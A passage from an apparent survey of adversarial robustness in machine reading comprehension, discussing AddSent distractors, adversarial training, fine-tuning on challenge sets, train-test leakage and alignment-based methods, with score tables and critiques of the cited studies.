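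The best model's score of 78.9 is close to the 79.5 that people scored on AddSent, but unlike the model, the people had not practised on thousands of sentences written by the same rules.

### The errors that remained

Wang and Bansal examined this model's remaining errors on AddSent. They report that the model took its answer from the distractor in 46 cases, or 33.3% of the errors, which implies about 138 errors in total. The model had also answered 88 of these 138 questions wrong on the original paragraph, so the distractor can account for at most 50 errors, or about 5% of the 1,000 questions.

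When the model chose an answer inside the distractor, usually either a name had been replaced or the distractor was malformed and really did answer the question. Only the errors on replaced names show a weakness in the model. WordNet is little help in correcting them, because it records that "foreign" is the opposite of "domestic" but not that NBC and ABC are different companies. Changed names were also more than twice as common as antonyms in the distractors that Jia and Liang examined. The model's score could not have risen so far unless it had learned to handle most changed names, but it did not handle them reliably.

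### Distractors of a different kind

Wang and Bansal describe the result as a general increase in robustness. Their four altered sets can't establish that, because all of them use the same rules to create the distractor. The sets differ in where the distractor goes and which fake answer it contains, but it is always a rewritten version of the question.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested the claim more directly. They trained four models on AddSentDiverse data and evaluated them on AddSent, on AddAny's strings of unconnected words, and on three new sets:

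- AddAnyExtend builds strings as AddAny does, but from a wider vocabulary that includes words from the paragraph.
- AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the answer, with the answer itself deleted.
- AddNegAns turns the answer sentence into a negative statement about something else, as in changing "I like this book" to "I do not like this movie".

The table below gives the results for BERT-base, which scored 88.4 on ordinary questions before the training and 88.3 after it. The last column gives the points regained through training as a share of those lost to the distractors. This is a fairer comparison than the raw gain because some of the sets lowered the score only slightly before the training.

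| Test | F1, trained on SQuAD only | F1, trained with AddSentDiverse | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 79% |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 91% |
| AddAnyExtend | 52.8 | 61.2 | 24% |
| AddAnsCtx | 74.4 | 76.9 | 18% |
| AddNegAns | 69.9 | 73.5 | 19% |

The recovery on AddAny is surprising because its strings are not sentences. Like AddSentDiverse's distractors, though, they contain many words from the question. BERT seems to have learned to avoid answers in text that repeats the question's words without answering it, which is more general than a rule about position but still specific to one kind of distractor. On the three sets that don't follow the form of the question, the training recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

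BERT-large and ERNIE 2.0, another pretrained encoder, showed much the same pattern. QANet, which has no pretraining, gained 25 points on AddSent but nothing on AddAny, and lost 2 to 5 points on each of the other sets. The four models gained an average of 1.7 points on the three new sets, compared with 26.6 on AddSent. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) found a similar limit in models that answer from retrieved documents. Training with distractors helped against the same type of noise, but not necessarily against other types.

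Liu and colleagues use a trained model's gradients, rather than rules for more kinds of distractor, to search for ten-word strings that change the model's answer. They insert these strings into training paragraphs, retrain the model, and repeat the process for up to five rounds. This comes close to the continually updated adversarial training that Jia and Liang had considered infeasible for text. Attacking only 5% of the training data in each round keeps the amount of computation manageable.

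BERT-base trained this way scored 70.7 on AddAnyExtend, over nine points better than with AddSentDiverse, but only 57.2 on AddSent. Its average over the five altered sets was 73.0, compared with 75.4 when trained with AddSentDiverse and 79.1 when trained with both. Models learn partly different things from the two methods, and training on meaningless strings does little to help a model handle a well-formed sentence about the wrong person.

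### When the suspicious sentence is true

A model might also pass these tests by rejecting any sentence that resembles the question too closely. AddSent can't detect this because its added sentences are never correct. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, built a test that can, using RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each.

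Their version of AddSent rewrites the question, completes it with one of the wrong options, and inserts the result at a random place in the passage. It does this twice for each question. For a question about what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, one distractor reads "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood." As in AddSentDiverse, both the position and the fake answer vary.

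Training on such passages raised RoBERTa's accuracy on them from 62.3% to 88.0%. The trained model scored lower on the unaltered passages, at 82.1%, so the distractors had made the questions easier for it. This is probably because the distractors name two of the three wrong options, so a model that rejects every option it finds in a question-like sentence has only two left to choose from.

Si and colleagues then completed the original question with the correct option and inserted the resulting sentence, which states the answer, into the passages. RoBERTa without distractor training scored 95.8% on these passages. The model trained on distractors scored 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to avoid the option given in such a sentence.

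SQuAD models trained on AddSentDiverse have probably not learned to reject every sentence that resembles the question. The true answer sentence in a SQuAD paragraph often resembles the question too, so that rule would sharply lower their scores on ordinary SQuAD questions. RACE answers rarely appear word for word in the passage, so the RACE model could apply the rule with almost no loss of accuracy. SQuAD models could still have learned a weaker version. One test would be to replace the answer sentence with a close restatement of the question that contains the correct answer.

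### Two distractors, and changes to the question or the answer

Maharana and Bansal started from AddSentDiverse and widened the range of alterations. One AddSentDiverse distractor lowered the F1 score of their RoBERTa-base model, which could decline to answer, by about 16 points to 65.50. A second lowered it to 45.31, and a third only to 43.49.

The second distractor is also a rewriting of the question. For "Which county is developing its business center?", the first distractor is "The county of Switzerland is developing its art periphery", and the second replaces "art periphery" with "home center". Both offer the same wrong answer, which may be why the pair lowers scores so much more than one distractor does.

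Their other four alterations change different parts of the task:

- AddAnswerPosition adds a distractor that contains the correct answer but is about something else, such as "Rankine cycle is the air engine's thermodynamic basis" for a question about the steam engine. The model gets credit only if it selects the answer from the original sentence.
- InvalidateAnswer deletes the sentence with the answer and adds a distractor, so the model should decline.
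- PerturbQuestion rewords the question with a paraphrasing network.
- PerturbAnswer replaces words in the answer sentence with synonyms.

The table gives the model's F1 before adversarial training, after training on AddSentDiverse alone, and after training on an equal mix of all six alterations. Maharana and Bansal don't report all the scores for the middle column.

| Test | SQuAD 2.0 only | With AddSentDiverse | With equal mix |
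|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.17 | – | 78.83 |
| One distractor | 65.50 | – | 68.00 |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.52 | 79.44 |
| AddAnswerPosition | 68.91 | – | 80.16 |
| InvalidateAnswer | 77.75 | 70.91 | 91.41 |
| PerturbQuestion | 43.67 | 45.23 | 60.91 |
| PerturbAnswer | 71.97 | 77.28 | 76.42 |

Some of the altered items are poor. The paraphrasing network turned "In what country is Normandy located?" into "Where does Normany exist?", which misspells the name and no longer asks for a country. A human annotator answered 85.6% of 96 altered questions correctly, but the sample had only 16 of each type, too few to show whether bad paraphrases are the main cause of PerturbQuestion's very low scores. Maharana and Bansal acknowledge that an error on AddAnswerPosition would make no practical difference to a user, who would see the right answer either way.

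Training on single distractors raised the score on pairs of distractors by 31 points. It barely helped with reworded questions, and it lowered the score on InvalidateAnswer by almost 7 points. This drop suggests that the model had learned to compare sentences and pick the best match for the question, which may be the distractor once the true answer sentence is gone. Alternatively, the training may have made the model less likely to decline to answer.

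The equal mix raised the score on every altered set but lowered it by 2.3 points on unaltered questions. The score on the test with one distractor rose only 2.5 points, which left it 11 points below the score on the supposedly harder test with two. Five other models that Maharana and Bansal trained on different mixes show a gap of the same size, so it isn't an accident of one run. They don't explain the gap, and until someone does, the high score on two distractors is weak evidence that these models can recognise a distractor.

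### Whether distractor training makes paraphrases harder

Training a model to react to small changes of wording could make it overreact to changes that don't matter. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) found a large effect of this sort in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*. They trained models on altered examples whose meaning had changed, then tested them on items in which synonyms had replaced some words without changing the meaning. Mnemonic Reader scored 52.0 F1 on these items, compared with 67.0 when trained only on ordinary examples. BERT-base scored 26.4, compared with 73.1.

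In Maharana and Bansal's results, by contrast, training on AddSentDiverse slightly raised the scores on both kinds of paraphrase. Unanswerable questions may explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues took their altered examples from SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions as well as from AddSent, and noticed that most of their models learned to choose "unanswerable". A model that learned to do this would also label many paraphrased questions unanswerable that it could otherwise have answered. Maharana and Bansal's training data already included unanswerable questions before they added the distractors, so the distractors were the only change.

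The damage can also be avoided by including paraphrased examples in the training data. When Zhou and colleagues did this, BERT-base scored 76.5 on the paraphrased items, higher than it did without any adversarial training. Mnemonic Reader recovered to 63.6, slightly below its original score.

### Searching for a better mix

Because an equal mix lowered the score on ordinary questions, Maharana and Bansal searched for proportions that would not. They compared two methods that repeatedly choose a mix, train a model on it, measure the model's F1 on a development set, and use the result to choose the next mix.

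In AutoAugment, a small neural network proposes three rules at a time. Each rule combines one of four distractor methods (or none) with one of two paraphrase methods (or none) and one of six probabilities. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible rules, and $90^3$, or 729,000, possible sets of three. The network uses reinforcement learning to find which proposals lead to high scores.

BayesAugment instead gives every combination of methods its own probability between 0 and 1. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried mix $x$, this provides a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. The next mix to try is the one that maximises

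$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours mixes it knows little about. BayesAugment needed about 100 rounds of training, while AutoAugment needed more than 1,000.

Both searches optimize for F1 on unaltered questions, either from SQuAD or from another dataset, and not directly for robustness. The table gives the results on held-out test questions from SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles) and TriviaQA (trivia questions with web pages). All the models trained only on SQuAD paragraphs, but the searches for the last two columns used development questions from the target dataset.

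| Training data | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 80.64 | 44.95 | 36.01 |
| Equal mix | 78.42 | 46.30 | 37.83 |
| AutoAugment | 81.06 | 46.82 | 37.88 |
| BayesAugment | 80.88 | 48.95 | 40.99 |

On SQuAD, the search removed the drop in performance caused by adversarial training but added little beyond that. BayesAugment's best mix for SQuAD used single distractors with a probability of 0.29 and never used two. The best mix for TriviaQA used every available combination to some degree. Varied distractors therefore seem more useful for unfamiliar text than for text like the training data.

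Part of the gain on NewsQA and TriviaQA may come from tuning the training settings, such as the learning rate, which Maharana and Bansal did after each search. They skipped this step when they tested the method on German, Russian and Turkish questions machine-translated into English. On these questions, BayesAugment gained 1.5 to 2.2 points over training without altered examples, and the equal mix gained 0.6 to 1.1.

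The models from the search kept most of the robustness that the equal mix had provided. The one tuned for TriviaQA scored 67.2 on SQuAD paragraphs with one distractor and 78.5 with two. A model's score on an alteration depended partly on whether its training mix included that alteration. On reworded questions, the TriviaQA model scored 60.4, while the NewsQA model, whose mix contained none, scored 54.7.

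Robustness also carried over to news articles. When Maharana and Bansal added AddSentDiverse distractors to NewsQA, a model trained on ordinary SQuAD data scored 42.4, six points below its score on the unaltered articles. Their best model for NewsQA scored 49.5 with the distractors, within about a point of its score without them. It had never trained on news articles, but its training data included distractors generated by the same procedure.

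## Fine-tuning on a few benchmark examples

The training experiments so far used thousands of altered paragraphs to make models more robust. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu and colleagues used a few hundred to find out why a test is hard. A model may fail on AddSent because it can't tell an answer from a lookalike, or only because it was never trained on paragraphs with a misleading sentence.

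The researchers take a model trained on an ordinary dataset and continue training it on a small number of examples from the hard test. They stop when its score on ordinary development questions hasn't improved for five passes through the examples, then score it on ordinary questions and on hard ones it did not train on.

Let $O$ and $C$ be the model's scores on the ordinary test and the hard (or "challenge") test before this extra training, and $C'$ its score on the hard test afterward. The share of the gap that the training closed is

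$$\frac{C' - C}{O - C}$$

The formula uses the old ordinary score, so a model can't close the gap by getting worse at ordinary questions.

### Three outcomes

| Ordinary score | Score on the hard test | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays high | Stays low | The model has a weakness that some exposure can't repair |
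| Falls | Rises or stays low | The hard test conflicts with the original data in some way |

Most of the examples come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. One test appends the words "and true is true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change its meaning but lowers models' scores. Fine-tuning a model called ESIM on only 100 of these altered examples closed over 90% of the gap between its scores on the ordinary and altered test sets, and its ordinary score stayed high. Evidently, ESIM was able to handle such sentences but had not seen any in its original training.

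Neither of the two models tested improved much on misspelled words, however, and a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model. That conclusion seems too strong for an experiment with at most 1,000 examples, since a model that learns nothing from 1,000 might still learn from 100,000.

### BiDAF after 400 examples

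Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 AddSent examples closed more than 60% of its gap, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by about 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Under the scheme above, this means AddSent conflicts with SQuAD. Liu and colleagues think the model probably took advantage of the distractor's fixed place at the end of the paragraph, but they didn't test this by moving the distractor. Jia and Liang's results with AddSentMod had already suggested the same explanation.

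The loss on SQuAD fits this explanation. Jia and Liang's training data had included the original paragraphs, but here the extra training used only examples from the hard test. If nearly all of these had a distractor at the end, training on them would rarely have penalized BiDAF for rejecting every last sentence. A model that never answered from the last sentence would lose roughly 11 points on SQuAD, by the estimate given earlier, so the loss of about 7% could mean that BiDAF had partly learned this rule. Scoring the SQuAD questions separately according to whether the answer is in the last sentence would test this.

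Some of the loss may also come from how the researchers chose the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. They tried four rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 and reported the one that scored best on the hard test. This slightly overstates the improvement, and it may favour rates that change the model more and so reduce its ordinary performance more.

### Three rules that pass a reasoning test

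Another test that Liu and colleagues examined was supposed to measure numerical reasoning. In one item, the first sentence gives Tim 350 pounds of cement, and the second gives him less than 750 pounds. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples, at a substantial cost to its ordinary score. It is hard to believe that a model learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs, so the researchers looked for something easier that it could have learned. They found three rules, applied in order:

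1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neutral", meaning that it neither follows nor contradicts. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
3. Otherwise, answer that the second sentence follows from the first. This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 items.

Together the rules get 6,233 of 7,596 items (82%) right without using any of the numbers in them, whereas guessing would get a third right. The rules fail on ordinary sentence pairs, which would explain why the score on those pairs fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model recovers easily on a hard test but gets worse on the original one, the hard test probably covers only one narrow aspect of a phenomenon.

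They also warn that we learn little from the method when almost all the examples in a test have the same answer. One of the inference tests contains only contradictions, so any model fine-tuned on it will learn to answer "contradiction" every time. AddSent's answers don't come from a fixed set, but they are never in the last sentence of an altered item, which is close to every item having the same answer.

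The scheme has a further problem, which they don't discuss. It gives the wrong diagnosis when a model learns a surface cue that does no harm on ordinary data. Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF closed 87% of its gap on AddSent with almost no loss on SQuAD. Under the scheme, this would mean that SQuAD had lacked variety and that the model had now learned what was missing. But most of its gain disappeared on AddSentMod. A good score on both tests therefore needs the same check as a good score on one.

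### Ambiguous examples and shuffled sentences

Chen and Tanrikulu fine-tuned ELECTRA-small for a single pass on up to 700 items from the public AddOneSent file. They then tested it on AddOneSent, on a copy of AddOneSent in which they had shuffled the sentences of every paragraph, and on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

They compared three ways of choosing the training items. The standard way is to pick them at random. Another is to pick only items with a distractor. For their own method, "cartographic inoculation", they first trained the model on the AddOneSent items for five passes and recorded its F1 on each item after every pass. They then selected the items with the highest variance. If an item's five scores are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is

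$$\frac{2 \times (0 - 0.6)^2 + 3 \times (1 - 0.6)^2}{5} = 0.24$$

Items that the model always gets right or always gets wrong have a variance of 0. The method therefore selects items on which the model keeps switching between right and wrong answers, which Chen and Tanrikulu call ambiguous. Many of these items had distractors.

| Training items | SQuAD F1 | AddOneSent F1 | Shuffled F1 | TriviaQA F1 |
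|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

Training on random items raised F1 by 10.3 points on AddOneSent but only 4.9 on the shuffled copy. Shuffling still leaves about one distractor in six at the end of its paragraph by chance, so the gain would probably have been even smaller on a test with no distractors there.

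Chen and Tanrikulu suggest that choosing ambiguous items may counteract this overfitting. Their best evidence is that, as the number of items grew, the model trained on random items stopped improving on the shuffled copy and then got worse, while the other two kept improving. But the final scores give little support. Shuffling lowered the score of the model trained on ambiguous items by 7.35 points and that of the model trained on random items by 7.40, compared with 2.0 for the model without this training. The model trained on ambiguous items did better on both versions of the test, but it apparently relied on position just as much.

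They also report that fine-tuning nearly eliminated this model's 15.3-point gap between SQuAD and AddOneSent. Its AddOneSent score rose by 12.4 points and its SQuAD score fell by 2.7. Measured against the original SQuAD score, the training closed 81% of the gap, and the drop on SQuAD accounts for most of the rest. All three models also lost between 1.8 and 4.5 points on TriviaQA. Fine-tuning on 700 ordinary SQuAD questions would have shown how much of that loss was due to the distractors.

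### Whether the training items were also test items

Chen and Tanrikulu describe no part of the AddOneSent file that they set aside for testing. Their numbers suggest that there was none. The exact match score for the model trained on ambiguous items was 76.89, which is 1,374 correct answers out of the file's 1,787 items. No whole number out of the 1,287 items left after training rounds to 76.89. The model trained on distractors scored 75.43, which again fits 1,787 items and not the 1,087 left over. (A separate breakdown gives the model trained on ambiguous items 74.6 instead, a figure that fits either total.)

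This makes the gains difficult to interpret. The model trained on 500 ambiguous items answered 237 more items correctly than before, and in principle all 237 could be among those 500. That is unlikely after one pass through the data, but we can't determine from the published totals how many were. The shuffled copy has the same problem because it contains the same questions and answers in a different order.

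Chen and Tanrikulu trained one model only on distractors, using 700 of the 728 distracting items they had counted. Removing these training items from the test would hardly have helped, because only 28 unfamiliar distracting items would have remained. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their fine-tuning examples from a separate training portion of the data, and from different passages.

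### Splitting a file with several versions of each question

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report the highest AddSent score of this kind, an exact match of 89.89 for ELECTRA-base. The model scored 68.90 before it was trained on a mixture of SQuAD and AddSent items. The researchers didn't test it on paragraphs where the distractor had been moved.

The public AddSent data has no training portion. The Hugging Face card lists only a validation split, taken from the SQuAD development set, so anyone training on AddSent items has to divide them up. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 items and don't state how they chose them. They apparently trained on one half of the 3,560 items and tested on the other half, which is better than testing on the training items. They report 14 AddSent scores for models trained on AddSent items, and every one corresponds to a whole number of correct answers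 out of 1,780, which fewer than one in five percentages would do by chance.

The model without this training scored 68.90, which is possible with a whole number of correct answers out of the full 3,560 items but not out of 1,780. The 21-point improvement therefore seems to compare scores on different sets of items. This matters little if the test half was chosen at random, because a model's score on it should be within a point or two of its score on the full set.

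A more serious concern is that versions of the same question may have ended up in different halves. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, reviews the ways test information can reach a model. One is when samples from the same source fall on both sides of the split. It cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found this to be among the most common forms of leakage in the fields they examined.

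Suppose an AddSent question has three approved distractors and so four items in all, counting the unaltered one. If the split assigned each item to a half at random, a test item would have three relatives, each with an even chance of being in the training half. The probability that at least one was there is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.875$$

For a question with five distractors, the probability that a test item has another item from the same question in the training half is 0.97. Over the whole file, based on the earlier estimates of altered and unaltered items, this would be true of more than 80% of test items. A model could then get many test items right by remembering answers. This problem would not arise if the researchers kept all the items for a question in the same half, but their description is compatible with either way of splitting the data.

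The mixture may not have contained the SQuAD test questions. Its 10,570 ordinary questions match the size of the SQuAD development set, but Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh elsewhere give 10,570 as the size of the entire mixture, which weakens that evidence. Another reason for doubt is that ELECTRA-small fell from 78.2 to 62.9 on SQuAD after training on a mixture with the same proportions, when training on the test questions should have improved its score.

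Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attribute that fall to ELECTRA-small's size. They argue that with 14 million parameters, compared with ELECTRA-base's 110 million, it lacks the capacity to learn both kinds of paragraph. But Chen and Tanrikulu's ELECTRA-small started from almost the same SQuAD score and lost only two or three points of exact match after training on AddOneSent items, so how the mixture was used must matter too.

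Raising the share of AddSent items from 10% to 50% lowered ELECTRA-small's scores on both tests, to 45.6 on AddSent and 44.9 on SQuAD. If the number of AddSent items was fixed, the training set also shrank, from about 17,800 examples at 10% to about 3,600 at 50%. That alone could have lowered the scores if each run started from the pretrained model rather than from one already trained on SQuAD.

The extra objective, which compares names and dates, increased the number of correct answers by 26 out of 1,780. These gains probably come from fewer than 26 questions, since several items can come from one question. A different objective, aimed at negation, gained nine items, although the researchers had attributed 40% of ELECTRA-small's errors to negation.

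Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave tests on other adversarial datasets to future work and mention AddOneSent first. Testing on AddOneSent couldn't rule out that the score of 89.89 comes partly from familiarity with AddSent, because both datasets use the same questions and fake answers and put the distractor at the end of the passage.

Wang and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*, raised ELECTRA-small's exact match on AddSent by 2.2 points without using any AddSent items. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's best mixture raised the same model's score by 12.6 points. Most of the gain from fine-tuning on AddSent therefore seems to depend on having seen AddSent items, though this comparison can't show whether the model learns a skill from those items or relies on a cue in them.

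### The same practice for every model

Researchers now use a method related to inoculation to compare language models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models on the training portion of each of 24 benchmarks before scoring them. They did this to correct for some models having already seen more material like a given test than others.

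They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from unequal preparation.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, adapted the idea to tests without a training portion. They trained each model on the test questions, supplying the correct answer to one and using the model's own majority vote as the answer to each of the others. On mathematics problems, specially trained versions of one model had scored 27 points higher on average than the original, but the difference nearly vanished after training on the test questions. Because this method is open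 to the same objection as Chen and Tanrikulu's work, Wang and Heckel also split one benchmark in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. The models did almost equally well on both.

Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting score as a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation, and recommend ordinary scores for judging a model that is ready for use. Much the same distinction applies to AddSent scores before and after fine-tuning. A user who gives a question-answering system a misleading document gets the performance measured before fine-tuning, even if the system could have learned to do better from 400 examples. The AddSent score after fine-tuning is also a poor measure of potential, because so much of it can come from learning the distractor's position.

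### What failure on an adversarial test shows

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models: passing or failing one test doesn't prove whether a model has a capacity. A child, for example, may fail a test because the question is worded confusingly. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means it lacks the competence.

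This defence is weaker than it might seem for the systems that failed on AddSent. They had trained on tens of thousands of questions in the same format, so confusion about the task can't explain their failures. Recognising that a sentence is about the wrong person is also part of answering questions from a paragraph. The defence does show, however, that these failures don't prove that systems of this design can't learn to do better.

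Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object more broadly to adversarial test sets, many of which consist of examples that a particular model got wrong. Any model that makes errors will do badly on a collection of its own errors, so its low score reveals little about its ability. Another model can score higher just by making different errors. Selecting failures also removes whatever the model already does well, so the test may cover less of the task. They would rather repair ordinary benchmarks, and they ask for four things: that a good score imply good performance on the task, that the answers be reliable, that the test be large or hard enough to detect real differences, and that it discourage harmful social bias.

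Bowman and Dahl's objection applies to AddSent only in part. Some of the drop on AddSent occurs because it deliberately uses the version of each question that a system does worst on. But the sixteen systems of 2017 still lost 29 points on AddOneSent, which doesn't select the worst version, compared with 39 on AddSent. Bowman and Dahl also cite Jia and Liang's work as evidence that datasets like SQuAD fail to isolate important behaviours. AddSent has more difficulty meeting their requirement that a system shouldn't be able to reach near-human scores without the skill being tested. It may meet that requirement for a model that has never seen the distractors, but it clearly doesn't for one that has trained on them.

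Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complains that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's results as if they described current systems, when later ones did much better. Bowman's table shows F1 on AddSent rising from 39 for ReasoNet in 2017 to 64 for BERT-base and 69 for XLNet-base, which would cut the error rate in half. However, the newer scores look like whole-file averages, whereas ReasoNet's is a per-question score. Yeh and Chen's 51.0 for BERT-base is probably the fairer comparison, and it implies only about a fifth fewer errors. Bowman's general point still holds, since the larger XLNet model that Miller and colleagues tested reached 76.5 with the same scoring as ReasoNet.

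Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, including Jia and Bansal, made the case for adversarial testing in *Dynabench* (2021), which appeared in the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper. They presented a website where people try to fool a current model with examples they write, and other people check that the examples are fair. New rounds use improved models, so the test changes over time. They argue that the worst case is much more interesting than the average case because systems in critical uses have to handle it. This purpose differs from Bowman and Dahl's. Someone deciding whether to rely on a system for medical records has reason to care about its worst errors, even if they are rare, but comparing two systems' general reading ability requires examples that represent ordinary text.

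*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), also co-written by Jia, more directly tested the worry that adversarial collection narrows the data, using training data for natural language inference. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote statements about a set of ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Experts separately wrote about 1,000 test items without a model.

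For the first four rounds, the data written without a model produced the best results. By the end, the model trained on examples written to fool a changing model made 26% fewer errors on the experts' items than the one trained on ordinary examples. Its training data was also more varied in vocabulary and grammar, the opposite of what Bowman and Dahl had feared. This is probably because a trick stopped earning writers a bonus once the model had learned it, so they had to find new ones. AddSent's rules don't change in response to a model, so 20 rounds of them would produce the same kinds of sentence each time. However, the experiment tested adversarial examples only as training data, so it doesn't answer Bowman and Dahl's complaint about low scores on tests made up of a model's own failures.

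## Improving robustness without training on distractors

A model trained on AddSent's distractors may score well because it recognises them. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers tried to make models more robust without showing them any distractors. If such a model improves on AddSent, it can't have learned where the distractors appear or which fake answers they contain. But the researchers knew the test and could design their methods to suit it.

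### Matching the question part by part

Chen and Durrett built a system that looks for support for every part of the question, a method they call sub-part alignment. Software first divides the question and the paragraph into predicates, which are mostly verbs, and arguments, the phrases for who or what was involved, when and where. In a graph, the system links each predicate to its arguments and links phrases that refer to the same thing, which can connect one sentence to another.

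The system then matches each part of the question to one part of the paragraph. BERT produces a vector for every part, and the score of a match, $S$, is the dot product of the two vectors. If question part $q_i$ matches paragraph part $c_{a_i}$, the total score of the alignment $\mathbf{a}$ is

$$f(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i S(q_i, c_{a_i})$$

The system searches for the alignment with the highest total score. Neighbouring parts of the question must match parts that are at most three steps apart in the paragraph's graph, so the system can't take the verb from one sentence and the name from an unrelated one. An ordinary BERT model then extracts the answer from the sentence that contains the match for the question phrase, such as "what day".

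One question asks what day Super Bowl 50 was played. The paragraph introduces Super Bowl 50 as a football game and later says that "the game" was played on February 7, 2016. The distractor gives the date of the Champ Bowl, and a standard BERT model outputs that date. This table uses invented scores to show how the alignment could avoid the error.

| Part of the question | Match in the original text | Score | Match in the distractor | Score |
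|---|---|---|---|---|
| played | played | 9 | played | 10 |
| what day | February 7, 2016 | 8 | August 18, 1991 | 9 |
| Super Bowl 50 | Super Bowl 50 | 8 | Champ Bowl | 2 |
| Total | | 25 | | 21 |

The distractor matches the question's verb and date better, but its poor match for the name lowers its score by more than those matches raise it. The method can still fail if the verb's score is high enough to outweigh a bad match elsewhere. In one of Chen and Durrett's examples, a very confident match between verbs forced "Luther's 95 Theses" to match "Jeff Dean".

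On altered AddSent items with a question word such as "who" or "what", the alignment system had an F1 of 50.5, compared with 39.2 for BERT. On ordinary SQuAD questions, it scored 84.5 and BERT scored 87.8. However, BERT has the same scores in a second comparison that covers every type of question, so the two systems may not have answered the same questions in the first. In the second comparison, BERT answered any question the alignment system couldn't process, and the combination scored 47.1 on the altered items. Its 7.9-point gain over BERT is therefore a safer estimate than the 11.3-point gain in the first comparison.

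Requiring the parts to fit together explains only some of this gain. When Chen and Durrett matched each part independently, the score on questions with a question word fell from 50.5 to 46.8. Some of the remaining gain may come from choosing a sentence before looking for the exact answer.

Min and colleagues trained a selector on SQuAD to find the sentence needed for the answer, and passed only that sentence to the question-answering model. This raised F1 on AddSent from 52.6 to 59.7 for one model, but only from 57.7 to 58.5 for another. The selector also made both models about six times as fast. When the researchers supplied the correct sentence, the models scored 84.2 and 82.5. The models could usually find the answer within the right sentence, so most of the lost F1 came from choosing the wrong sentence.

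### Ruling out mismatched names

Because every match has its own score, Chen and Durrett could forbid certain matches without retraining the system. Under their hard entity constraint, a part of the question that contains a named entity can match only a part of the paragraph with exactly the same entities, so "Super Bowl 50" can no longer match "Champ Bowl".

With this constraint, the system answered only 60% of the questions. Its F1 on those was 71.4, compared with 62.8 for the unconstrained system on all questions. The 62.8 equals the system's score on AddOneSent, so both figures probably come from that test. If refusals counted as zero, the constrained system would score about 43. The system refused some questions because the graph had no path from the named entity to the correct answer, for example when two sentences were related in meaning but had no phrases referring to the same thing.

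A more flexible rule is to refuse to answer when the weakest match in an alignment scores far below the best match overall. In the invented example, the best match scores 10. The weakest match is 8 points below that in the distractor's alignment, but only 2 points below it in the correct alignment. This rule gave a higher F1 than the entity constraint at the same coverage.

Chen and Durrett chose the entity constraint after examining AddSent and AddOneSent, where mismatched names typically caused the errors. Its designers had therefore studied distractors, even though the model never trained on them. The constraint would not help against a distractor that changed only "domestic" to "foreign".

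Zhou and colleagues made mismatched answers less probable instead of forbidding them. Their method, posterior regularisation, starts with the probability $p(y \mid x)$ that a model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$, and adjusts it:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(C \sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x,y)\Big)$$

Each $f_l$ compares the question with the sentence containing the answer, and should be positive if they agree and negative if they conflict. One compares entities, another checks for synonyms and antonyms, and a third compares verbs. $C$ and $\lambda_l$ set the strength of the constraints, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, supply the relations between words.

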